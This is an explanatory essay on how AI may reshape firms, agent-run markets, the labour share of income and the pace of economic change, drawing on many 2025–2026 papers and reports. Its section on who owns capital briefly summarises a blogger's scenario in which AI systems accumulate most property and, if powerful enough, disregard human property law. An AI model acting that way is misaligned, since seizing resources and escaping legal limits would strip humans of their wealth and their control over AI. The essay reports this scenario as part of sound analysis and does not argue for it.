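
### What could keep decisions local?

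Some knowledge may be hard to codify. A good waiter notices that a customer is annoyed before the customer complains, and an experienced radiologist may recognise a disease too rare to appear often in any training data. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept these examples but point out that they are hard to reconcile with the premise that AI can do all human cognitive work. They expect humans to keep an advantage only in increasingly rare cases.

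Distance is a more lasting obstacle. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a rover on Mars has to make many of its own decisions, and a drone in combat may need to react in milliseconds. Even a fully automated economy would therefore leave some choices to machines on the spot. Contracts between machines would also remain incomplete, because nobody can list every situation in advance. But few businesses need to react as fast as a drone, and a café could easily wait a tenth of a second for a decision from headquarters.

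Law can also prevent centralisation, even when centralising would be efficient. Competition authorities can block a merger, privacy rules can stop a company from pooling its customers' data, and licensing rules can require a human doctor or pilot. People may want a human judge to pass sentence even if a machine would be more consistent. These limits depend on politics, so they could last for a century or disappear after one election.

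Brynjolfsson and Hitzig conclude that the exceptions will cover a shrinking part of the economy, though they allow that local decisions may work better during turbulent periods. Among other evidence, they cite tests in which single AI agents often beat teams of agents. Those tests compared ways of arranging software, using models from 2025 or earlier, so they have little bearing on whether a chain should own its cafés.

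### Knowledge can also flow outwards

Goldfarb objects that headquarters holds tacit knowledge too. In many franchises, the operating manual already spells out much of what the local manager does. The knowledge that is hard to copy is at headquarters, where people know how to run a marketing campaign or negotiate with suppliers. If AI can make that expertise available to anyone, a café owner may no longer need a franchise.

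AI can also give one person abilities that used to require a large organisation. A restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock as well as a national chain does. In one experiment Goldfarb cites, individuals with AI did as well at an innovation task as teams without it. Online platforms already do this to some extent. Shopify gives small sellers sophisticated tools for payments and logistics, while the sellers decide what to make and what to charge.

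Finally, Goldfarb argues that AI may spread quickly and widely. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launching, and 40% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI by late 2024. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give no particular reason why transformative AI would spread less widely. But a lot depends on the suppliers, because no AI company can easily dictate terms to the café owner if several companies sell competing models or good open-weight models remain available.

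This reply fits into the original model, because an AI that teaches a manager what headquarters knows will increase α, the share of value the manager could get alone. With ten cafés and a headquarters that can follow all of them, the threshold for λ rises from 1.12 when α is 0.1 to 1.61 when α is 0.5, so the coordination gain of 1.5 no longer guarantees that central ownership wins. AI could increase both K and α, and the theory doesn't determine which effect would be stronger. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig grant that AI can favour decentralised ownership when headquarters' knowledge becomes transferable, but they expect coordination to matter more in businesses whose parts depend heavily on one another.

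Goldfarb doesn't claim that decentralisation would always be good. Tools that help small firms also help small groups of criminals, and could make cyberattacks and disinformation easier. Goldfarb also doesn't think the model supports sweeping conclusions about planned economies, because by the same logic the opposite result would point to a new age of entrepreneurial capitalism.

The platform example also supports both answers. Thousands of sellers on Shopify make their own decisions, but they all depend on a company that sets the fees and writes the rules. This arrangement disperses decisions about products but concentrates control over access to customers.

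AI's effect on the size and structure of firms may depend on whether it is better at routine work or at solving hard problems. Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, model firms in which workers handle ordinary cases and pass difficult ones to more knowledgeable "solvers". Law firms often work this way. Workers who know more ask fewer questions, so a solver can supervise more of them.

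If AI agents know about as much as the workers, they take over routine jobs and some workers move up to solving problems. The best solvers then supervise AI agents that know less than the people they used to supervise, so their teams shrink. Less expert solvers get larger teams. If AI agents know as much as the solvers, some solvers move down to routine work, and those who remain supervise larger teams of people or machines. In both cases, some people still know more than the AI. Superintelligence would leave no problems that only a human could solve, so the human solvers in this model would have nothing left to do.

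### When AI agents do the buying and selling

AI may also change which jobs a firm does for itself. Coase argued that companies exist because using markets takes time and money. If he was right, companies should do less in-house as these transaction costs fall. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents to cut them sharply. A furniture maker that employs a bookkeeper and a delivery driver because finding reliable outsiders is a nuisance could instead have an agent collect thirty quotes every month.

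Agents can also bargain more persistently than people, who soon get bored or have something better to do. An agent can haggle with many sellers at once and start months early. Shahidi and colleagues imagine one that begins negotiating a summer 2027 rental in January 2026. With agents doing the work, it becomes worth negotiating over purchases that would never have justified a person's time.

The saving might be smaller than it looks, because everyone else will have agents too. If sending a tailored job application takes no effort, employers will get thousands of them and have to pay to sort through them. Sellers may respond to shopping agents by making their prices harder to compare. The internet mostly failed to bring different shops' prices together, though many economists had expected it to.

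It also matters who provides the agent. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that customers bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends them. A shopping site's own agent may work more smoothly there than an outside one, but it may also steer customers towards the site's preferred sellers. If large sites refuse to deal with outside agents, small sellers will reach customers only on the sites' terms.

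Agents can lower costs inside a firm as well, since they can coordinate and monitor employees as easily as contractors. Responsibility for the work may also discourage firms from contracting it out. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) argues that a firm that uses an AI-supported output may have to explain and defend it, even if outsiders did most of the work. A bank could buy loan assessments from a network of agents at half the cost of using its own staff, but it would still have to justify a refusal to the customer and the regulator, so it may keep the assessments in-house.

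*The Headless Firm* (2026) argues that a firm's best structure depends on how quickly knowledge goes out of date, as well as on the cost of coordination, and predicts the growth of "scalable boutiques". These theories are too new to have been checked against much data, but researchers have started to test whether agents can trade at all.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which some AI agents ordered Mexican food for customers and others represented restaurants. A customer might want particular dishes plus live music, and an order counted as a success only if it met every requirement. When the researchers gave agents the three best-matching restaurants, the best models got customers close to the best possible deals. With ordinary search, the commercial models still did better than choosing the cheapest restaurant that served the right dishes.

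However, the agents did worse when they had more choice. When the number of search results rose from three to a hundred, customers' gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on a minimal reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, which gave speed an advantage of 10 to 30 times over quality. In such a market, a small restaurant with better food could lose to a chain with faster software. All of these models are more than a year old, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current agents, but a bias like this would matter in any market where agents choose.

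Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested AI agents trading real goods. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then traded for a week without consulting them again. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, for items including a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls. Almost half of the participants said they would pay for such a service.

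Anthropic also ran parallel versions of the market in which some people had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and others a weaker one, Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, sellers with the stronger model got $2.68 more on average, and buyers with it paid $2.45 less. These differences are large given the median price of $12. One broken folding bike sold for $65 with the stronger model and $38 with the weaker one. Yet people rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on the results.

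The participants were volunteers from a company that makes AI agents, trading with their own colleagues, so results might differ in a tougher market. If the pattern holds, its effect on small firms depends on what good agents cost. A market stall that can rent the same agent as a supermarket will bargain on more equal terms than it does today. If the best agents are expensive, or if companies keep them for their own use, lower trading costs will mostly benefit firms that are already rich, and their trading partners may not notice that they are getting worse deals.

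### What do the business statistics show?

If AI favours large firms, their share of sales should rise fastest in the industries that use the most AI, and branch managers there should make fewer decisions. If it favours small firms, new firms should survive and take sales from established companies, and companies should outsource more of their work. Sales and employment should be measured separately, because a few people with good AI could run a very large business. Official data on large and small firms' shares of sales and jobs usually arrive a couple of years late, so the best evidence for 2026 is about new businesses.

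Americans filed 501,609 applications to start businesses in October 2026, the seventh month in a row above half a million (Duprey, 2026, *Americans Just Filed 500,000 New Business Applications for the 7th Straight Month*). The monthly average in 2018 and 2019 was 292,344. But an application is only a request for a tax number, and many applicants never open a business.

Only 6.8% of October's applicants said they planned to pay wages, and the Census Bureau projects that 27,867 of the month's applications, or 5.6%, will lead to a business with employees within a year. The number of new employers doesn't seem to be growing. The Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics* (2025) counted 535,041 applications in November 2025 and projected 31,434 new employers. In September 2026 there were almost exactly as many applications, but the projection was about 8% lower, at 29,022. The agency revises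 these figures, so the fall may not be real.

Duprey thinks AI is the most likely cause of the rise in applications, because it can draft the website, advertisements and accounts that a founder once had to pay other people for. PYMNTS's *Business Applications Jump 24% as AI Lowers Startup Costs* (2026) offers some support for this, reporting that the trading firm Citadel Securities found the strongest growth in the sectors most exposed to AI. The Citadel research note also counted 5.6 million applications in 2025, up 24% since ChatGPT's launch. That implies about 375,000 a month at the time of the launch, already far above the 2019 level, so AI can't explain a large part of the increase since 2019. Duprey also points to low consumer confidence, which may lead people with jobs to set up a second source of income in case they lose the first.

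*AI as "Co-founder"* (2025), a study of China, gives stronger evidence that AI itself is responsible, because it compares different places over the same period. It uses company registrations up to the end of 2024, broken down by small area. After ChatGPT's release, new firms appeared much faster in areas that already had more people with AI skills. The increase came entirely from small firms and accounted for 6% of new firms nationally. Fewer large firms entered, and new firms had less capital and smaller founding teams than before. The effect was strongest among first-time founders and businesses that needed little finance. Areas with many AI specialists may have been growing for other reasons too, and registrations don't show how many of these firms survived or took customers from larger ones.

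So far, AI seems to be helping people start very small businesses, which is closer to what Goldfarb expects than to what Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict. But the largest companies' share of sales could keep rising even if a million one-person firms appeared, because most one-person firms sell very little. They also pay for software every month, and Duprey expects the boom to help the companies that sell this software more than it helps workers.

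## Who would earn the income if machines did most of the work?

A one-person firm that runs on AI agents spends money on software instead of wages. If most of the economy worked that way, more of a country's income would go to people who own machines, software and buildings, and less to workers. Economists call workers' part of national income the labour share and the rest the capital share. The capital share has stayed between about 20% and 40% in rich countries, even though machines have been taking over jobs since the Industrial Revolution.

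*Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Trammell and Patel, gives the usual explanation that production needs both machines and people. A delivery company with ten drivers gains almost nothing from an eleventh van, so as vans become plentiful, each van earns less and drivers earn more. If vans could drive themselves, the eleventh would be nearly as useful as the tenth, and owners could keep adding vans without the return on them falling much.

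### A formula for capital's share

If workers and owners of capital each earn what the last unit of labour or capital adds to output, a standard formula gives capital's share of income:

aK^ρ / (aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ)

K is the amount of capital, L is the amount of labour, and a is the weight of capital in production. The parameter ρ (rho) measures how easily capital can replace labour. It is 1 when the two are interchangeable and negative when substitution is hard.

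If a is 0.5 and there is one unit of capital per unit of labour, capital gets half the income whatever ρ is. Now suppose investors raise that to nine units of capital. If ρ is 0.5, so substitution is easy, K^ρ is 3 and capital's share rises to 75%. If ρ is −1, so substitution is hard, K^ρ is 1/9 and capital's share falls to 10%.

Workers' pay can rise even if their share of income falls. In the easy case, the extra capital quadruples output, so workers' quarter of the new total is twice what they earned before. In the hard case, output rises by only 80%, but workers get 90% of the total and their pay more than triples. Wages stay the same only when ρ is 1, in which case capital's share is 90%.

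Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which consistently found that capital has been hard to substitute for labor in the United States. Even computers depend heavily on human work. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, Trammell said that capital's share of the income from American computers and electronics is only about 50%, counting the whole supply chain. But these figures are for machines that need people to run them. AI good enough to do without people would change ρ, so the old estimates don't show what would happen next.

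### Wages while machines are taking over

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models the period in which machines take over one task after another. It ranks tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them, and assumes that those needing the least are automated first. Automation pushes wages up by raising output, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, but it also pushes wages down by moving displaced workers into those tasks, where they compete with one another.

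As machines become able to do more tasks, wages rise at first and later fall. Suppose there are ten units of capital for each worker and the tasks depend strongly on one another. Pay climbs steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks. It starts to plunge at about 83%, and has fallen by roughly 85% by the time machines can do about 91% of tasks. At that point, so few tasks still require humans that some people go back to work that machines can also do, and a worker earns no more than a unit of capital. Rising wages therefore don't show that workers are safe, because pay in this example peaks shortly before it collapses.

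More investment can postpone the fall or prevent it. As people build more machines, human work becomes scarce again and its price goes up, so Korinek and Suh describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and the building of capital. They simulate four versions of it:

- Machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year and never finish. Output grows about 2% a year, and wages keep rising.
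- Machines can do everything within 20 years. Wages rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete.
- Machines can do everything within five years. Wages collapse after about three.
- Machines quickly take over many tasks, but some remain out of reach. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year.

If some tasks always remain unautomated, wages depend on the speed of automation. With the values Korinek and Suh chose, wages grow fastest in the long run when machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks each year. Above 18%, investment can't keep up and wages collapse to a little over a third of their starting level. The values, for things like productivity and people's patience, are standard in economic models and don't come from data on AI, so the percentages illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts.

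Two additions to the model have opposite effects on wages. If production also needs resources in fixed supply, such as land or certain minerals, their scarcity limits investment. Giving these resources a 10% share of income makes wages peak after about ten years, even in the slow scenario. But if AI also automates research, technology can improve so fast that wages start rising again after a collapse. Korinek and Suh expect both effects to matter, but don't combine them in one model.

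### Wages once machines can do everything

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) asks what happens in the long run, when AI can do every job and computing power keeps growing. He separates bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. Energy production and science are probably bottlenecks. Hospitality and literature may be supplementary, since an economy could keep growing with a fixed number of novelists.

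In this model, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, though people may work alongside them. A person's wage then depends on how much computing power their work saves. If a machine needs $30 of computing to do what a translator does in an hour, the translator can earn $30 an hour. If researchers halved the computing that translation needs and nothing else changed, the translator's pay would roughly halve too.

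People may keep some supplementary work, but only because they do it for less than the machines would cost, so they would have little power to ask for a raise. Fortune (2026) reported Restrepo's finding as a prediction that most human work won't be automated, but the finding is only that some of it may not be.

Labour's share of income still falls towards zero, because computing power keeps growing after wages stop. Suppose that replacing everyone's work would take 100 units of computing power and the economy has 900. Labour's share can then be at most 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. If computing power grows to 9,900 units, labour's share can be at most 1%, even though nobody's pay has fallen.

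Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, finds that average wages would be higher than before AGI. Korinek and Suh find that wages could collapse, but part of the difference may lie in the starting point. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, the wage after full automation equals the wage with no automation. Workers lose the extra pay they earned while machines made human labour scarce, which would still be a collapse for someone with a mortgage based on that pay.

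In *Discussion*, a comment on Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026) point out that how suddenly this happens depends on what limits AI. If computing power is scarce, employers can automate only a little more each year, and wages adjust smoothly. If the limit is what AI can do, one new model could make a whole profession replaceable, and wages in that profession would drop abruptly.

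### Would the richest owners end up with nearly everything?

Neither model addresses who owns the capital. Trammell and Patel start from the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that wealth concentrates over time because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because a growing stock of capital lowered the returns on capital and raised wages. If machines could fully replace workers, accumulating capital would no longer have those effects.

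Wealth is already much less equal than income. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything, American income before redistribution scores 0.42 and wealth 0.75. Share ownership appears to score well over 0.9, and 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022. If all income came from capital, and everyone's wealth earned the same return, the income score would rise to about 0.75, higher than the record for any country, which is 0.63 in South Africa in 2014.

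But returns would probably differ. About half of the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in property, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house is of no use to a robot factory. The fastest-growing companies are often private, and only founders, early staff and large investors can buy into them. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now.

Small differences would then compound. If two families each earn 10% a year on the same fortune, and one reinvests half of its income while the other reinvests four-fifths, the second will be four times as rich after fifty years. Today, the first family's children could make up some of the difference by working, but in Trammell and Patel's scenario they couldn't. A poor country also couldn't catch up with a rich one by putting its cheap labour to better use.

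The essay drew many replies. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share of income could rise a long way but doubts that it would reach 100%. If machines still need people for something, the share can reach 100% only if capital keeps growing without limit. Investors will fund that growth only if each new machine earns enough to cover its loss of value and pay them for waiting to spend their money. AI hardware loses value quickly because next year's version is better. If it loses 30% a year and savers want another 3%, new hardware must always earn more than 33% of its price each year. Otherwise capital's share might level off at 70% or 80%.

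This is the best economic objection to the claim that workers' share would vanish, though inequality could still be large. It also reveals an assumption in Korinek and Suh's simulations that, once labour is no longer scarce, each extra unit of capital adds 0.5 units of output a year, however much capital there already is. That is well above even Albrecht's hurdle, and nobody knows the true figure for an economy run by machines. Albrecht also disputes Trammell and Patel's remedy, a heavy global tax on capital, arguing that workers could end up bearing much of its cost.

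Others think people will keep paying for human work because a human does it. Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* points out that farming occupied 81% of Americans in 1810 and 1% two centuries later, while people found better-paid work that nobody in 1810 could have imagined. The economist Alex Imas, in the interview with Patel, expects demand for services where a person's involvement is part of the product, such as a doctor explaining a diagnosis made by a machine. If machine-made goods became so cheap that people spent less on them in total, as happened with food, labour's share of income could rise.

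An experiment by Imas and his colleagues gives this some support, but also suggests a limit. People offered much more money for a unique art print by a human than for one by AI. When they heard that there would be 500 copies, they offered much less for the human's print but the same amount for the AI print. If the premium depends on a feeling of connection with one person, it may support portrait painters better than people who work for large companies.

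Trammell replies that people could spend the money on new products instead. A medieval Mongolian economist might have predicted that people would soon have enough horses and yogurt and would spend the rest of their money on singers. But people invented cars, films and thousands of other things to buy, and singers still get a tiny share of spending. He expects the same to happen again, but accepts that either outcome is possible.

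The blogger thezvi, in *Dos Capital*, questions Trammell and Patel's more basic assumptions that humans would still own the capital and that courts would still protect it. If AI systems could own property and invest better than people, they would gradually acquire most of it. If they were powerful enough, they might ignore human property law. All the income could then go to capital without today's shareholders getting any of it.

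### Income for capital is not the same as income for AI companies

A lower labour share of income wouldn't necessarily make AI companies rich. Capital income includes a landlord's rent and a chip maker's profit as well as OpenAI's or Anthropic's earnings, and competition affects how much each of them receives.

Suppose an insurer pays its claims staff $10 million a year and then replaces them with AI. The staff lose their wages, however the saving is divided. If only one AI company has a good enough model, it can charge the insurer almost $10 million a year. If several companies sell equally good models, the price might fall to $2 million, close to what the models cost to run. The insurer keeps the other $8 million at first, but once its rivals also switch to AI, insurers compete by cutting premiums, and most of the saving goes to policyholders. The AI company may pay $1.5 million of its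 $2 million to the data centre's owner.

Restrepo's model is an extreme version of the competitive case. In it, AGI is a method for turning computing power into work, and all the income goes to workers and owners of computing power, with none for inventing the method. Carvalho describes the opposite extreme, in which AI companies are so well protected from competition that they absorb much of the energy and logistics industries. He treats this as an unlikely catastrophe and says it depends on how cheaply rivals can catch up with the leading models. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in under two years, so such protection doesn't seem to exist yet.

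The owners of chips and data centres are in a stronger position for now. Anthropic's purchase commitments are nearly all for computing, so much of what its customers pay will go to its suppliers. Patel notes that the H100, one of Nvidia's older AI chips, cost more to rent in mid-2026 than three years earlier, even though much better chips had appeared. The price was higher because better models had made each hour of computing more valuable.

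High returns like these attract investment, which tends to bring them down. In Korinek and Suh's model, computing power earns unusually high returns just after a burst of automation, but those returns fall back to the ordinary return on capital as people build more of it. They warn that this adjustment may take a long time. Patel cites work by the economist Chad Jones finding that computing's share of the economy shrank even as the number of transistors grew trillions of times over.

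Land and energy are harder to multiply, so their owners might gain most in the end. Trammell and Patel estimate that about 5% of world income goes to natural resources, and they see few signs that this share is rising. They expect it to grow only when solar panels and robot factories start to fill the planet. An oil state could do well before then, but resource owners as a group would wait a long time for their share to grow.

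### What pay and jobs looked like in 2026

American employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, the International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (2026). The year was on track to be the first below half since records began in 1929. Economists would expect the share to fall if machines were starting to replace workers, but much less dramatic causes could also explain the drop.

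The figure leaves out what self-employed people earn from their own work. Broader measures include an estimate of it, which is one reason people often put the labour share at about 60%. The ten-point gap is mostly a difference in definitions and doesn't mean workers have just lost a tenth of national income. Gross income also includes the money companies need to replace worn-out and outdated equipment. When companies buy more chips that lose value within a few years, employees' share can fall without shareholders becoming better off.

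Economists don't agree that the labour share has been in long decline. Imas cites research finding that, with consistent accounting methods, the American share hasn't fallen. He was speaking before the third-quarter figures came out, so he wasn't explaining them, but the research is a reason for caution about comparisons with 1929. Total pay can also rise while labour's share of income falls, if profits rise faster.

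The jobs figures relate more directly to office work. Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) reports an estimate by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, that America has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected from its pre-pandemic trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers name AI as a possible cause. They attribute the gap to hires that companies never made, so the 1.5 million does not count workers who lost their jobs to a machine.

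The timing makes it hard to blame AI for all of this. According to Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026), jobs in finance, information and professional services began to decline in late 2022, about when ChatGPT came out. Companies could hardly have replaced many people with it that quickly. They had also hired too many people during the pandemic and were streamlining their operations. An estimate of missing jobs that extends the growth of the 2010s into 2026 includes the jobs lost for all of these reasons.

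Levanon (2026), the institute's chief economist, adds in *2026 Colloquium on Global Competitiveness* that immigration policy has held back job growth and that the working-age population has stopped growing. Levanon still thinks AI is starting to eliminate office jobs. A shortage of workers could slow hiring everywhere, but it doesn't explain why office jobs disappeared while other employers added millions. That contrast is better evidence of AI's effect than the total number of jobs, though some of it would also have come from companies that overhired office staff in 2021.

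Imas said in June that one had to "squint" to see any effect of AI across the whole labour market, and that demand for senior software engineers had, if anything, increased. The Stanford findings on young workers suggest the effect may be larger for people starting their careers. Journalists have been just as divided. Burning Glass Institute's *In the news* lists an Economist headline from September 2026 about an "AI jobs boom", and a Business Insider one from October about office jobs becoming scarce while white-collar business thrives.

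These figures cannot yet show which of Korinek and Suh's scenarios is most accurate. Even the one in which wages rise forever includes a small decline in the labour share. A sustained fall in pay for work that AI has learned to do, while companies kept investing heavily in machines, would be much stronger evidence of a collapse.

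## How fast could the economic changes arrive?

In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages keep rising if machines take over human work slowly, but collapse after about three years if machines can do everything within five years. Forecasters' dates differ by more than a decade, partly because they are predicting different events. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three predictions that people often combine: AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, this will quickly lead to superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world soon after it arrives. Someone could expect superintelligence next year and still think hospitals and building sites will take thirty years to change.

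### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, imagine that everything people discovered and invented between 1925 and 2025 had arrived by 1935. In this scenario, physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, and the first atomic bomb test follows about 200 days later. Astronauts walk on the moon in 1929. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a different and much riskier decision.

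If people's thinking sped up too, the same events would just happen faster. But new technology doesn't help a judge read faster or a voter learn faster. In a second version of the thought experiment, inventions arrive at the historical rate but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Managers would have a tenth of the usual time to notice that a new product had made theirs obsolete, and regulators a tenth of the usual time to find out whether it was safe.

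MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably produce a century of technological progress in under ten years. They expect this period to start soon after AI can do research as well as people can, whenever that happens.

### From better AI to faster progress

The argument builds on the idea of an intelligence explosion, which Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, credits to the mathematician I. J. Good. AI researchers surveyed for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gave a median estimate of roughly even odds that, once AI did nearly all research and development, the feedback loop behind such an explosion could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median was much the same in 2016.

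Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into steps. Better models do more of an AI company's research, the extra labour raises the company's total research effort, and more effort produces better models. The loop could fail at any of these steps. AI might write code well but choose bad experiments, many AI programmers might have to wait for the same chips, or each improvement might be much harder to find than the one before.

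Progress in AI would then have to produce progress in everything else. For this step, MacAskill and Moorhouse use a formula from growth theory, in which the growth rate of technology is proportional to

S^p / A^q

S is total research effort and A is the level of technology. The exponent p is less than 1 because researchers working at the same time often duplicate one another's work, and q is positive because people tend to make the easy discoveries first. Following estimates by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, MacAskill and Moorhouse set p at 0.75 and q at 2.4.

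With these values, making progress ten times as fast takes about 21.5 times the research effort, since 21.5^0.75 is about 10. Because discoveries keep getting harder, effort would then have to grow by 40% a year to maintain that speed, compared with the 4% a year at which human research effort grows now. Ten years of 40% growth multiplies effort by another 29, so the total increase is about 620-fold.

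AI might do the work of far more scientists than anyone could train. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's cautious scenario, power shortages prevent larger training runs and AI doesn't speed up its own development, but AI's research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade.

Research also needs laboratories, equipment and manual labour, which won't grow as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the required increase in research effort to 10,000-fold, still a thousand times less than AI would supply. But their formula lets enough extra thinking make up for any shortage of equipment. In an alternative model that they credit to Trammell, extra researchers help less and less because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then makes technology grow by 19.6% a year. That is above the roughly 15% needed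 to fit a century of progress into a decade, but it doesn't yet allow for discoveries getting harder. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that on these assumptions the case "no longer seems clear".

### What one slow step can do

Suppose a company needs 100 days to bring out a new glue. Design and paperwork take 80 days, and AI can do them. Testing whether the glue holds takes the other 20, and AI can't shorten it. If AI cuts the 80 days to zero, the company still needs 20, so it works five times as fast. If AI could remove 95 of the 100 days, the company would work twenty times as fast. In general, removing a share s of the total time gives a speed-up of 1/(1 − s). Fitting a century of progress into a decade takes a tenfold speed-up, which means removing 90% of the time.

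Most of the gain comes early. If AI does its part of the work ten times as fast as people did, the glue takes 28 days instead of 100. If AI then becomes ten times faster again, the glue takes 20.8 days, which saves only about another week.

Economists find a similar pattern in spending, called Baumol's cost disease, in which industries whose productivity grows slowly take up a rising share of the economy. A family might spend $500 a month on software and tutoring, which AI can make cheaper, and $500 on care for a grandparent, which it can't. If the price of software and tutoring drops by 90% and the family buys the same amount, it saves $450 a month. A second 90% drop saves only $45 more, and care then makes up 99% of the family's spending. Further gains in living standards would depend almost entirely on improving the care.

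MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could also shorten the slow steps. If experiments are the bottleneck, it becomes worth putting the equivalent of millions of years of human thought into designing the most useful ones. AI could also reuse old data or replace some experiments with simulations. The glue company might learn as much from 5 days of well-chosen tests as it did from 20 days of testing.

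They also point out that overall progress is an average, so rapid advances in mathematics and computer science could outweigh a standstill in medicine. That may be true of technology, but it is less reassuring about the economy, because a century's worth of progress mostly in mathematics and software would do little for patients waiting for a kidney.

### AI as normal technology

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy. They also count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They separate three stages of change. Invention produces new AI methods, innovation turns those methods into products, and adoption happens when people decide to use the products. In Narayanan's slides on the paper, language models are the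 invention, AI code editors are the product, and the early adopters are individuals who use the editors to make simple apps.

Each stage of putting AI to use limits how fast the economic changes can arrive. A hospital can't use a new diagnostic model until somebody has built a product around it, checked it on the hospital's own patients and changed the doctors' routines. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because AI does good or harm when people deploy it rather than when a company develops it.

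The argument is weakest for AI research itself. An AI company can develop a model, build tools around it and use both in-house, so it avoids most of the delays that a hospital faces. Anthropic reported that Claude was leading more than 26% of its AI research and development work by August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

In response to Anthropic's chart, Narayanan argued that delegating tasks to AI is several steps away from faster progress, and further from an intelligence explosion. Many software companies now have AI write almost all their code, but they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. Narayanan expects people to keep doing the work between tasks, such as settling what a customer wants, because nobody can specify it well enough to delegate it to AI. That work would be part of the glue company's 20 days.

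### Why forecasts shortened in November

Many recent changes in forecasts followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

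The twofold figure is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other labs' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this study, says superintelligence would follow within a year if the acceleration compounds, but calls this a naive extrapolation.

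The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, changed its forecasts five days after METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that in 2027 a company will have AI it would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers, unless companies deliberately slow down. Previously, even Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected such AI soonest, gave it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The group also puts the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%.

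Lifland and colleagues tried several methods, and the central estimates mostly fall between February 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the methods largely extrapolate from the same recent burst of progress.

The group's record is also a reason for caution. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to 75%. Kokotajlo moved his median date for automating programming from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead hardly changed their forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). At the time, their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of the acceleration they now think had happened by November. They deserve credit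 for publishing all this, but their forecast moved so far because of one report that it may well move again.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away.

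Patel's main reason is that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI has become so good at. A company doesn't need a deep theory of why a new training method works if a test shows that it does. An AI that tries thousands of combinations of known ideas could make a lot of progress without much originality. One AI researcher told Patel that people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier than they did.

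In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel says that current models can't automate all white-collar work because they lack basic learning abilities. He expects automated research to supply those abilities, so his forecast for white-collar work depends on his forecast for AI research.

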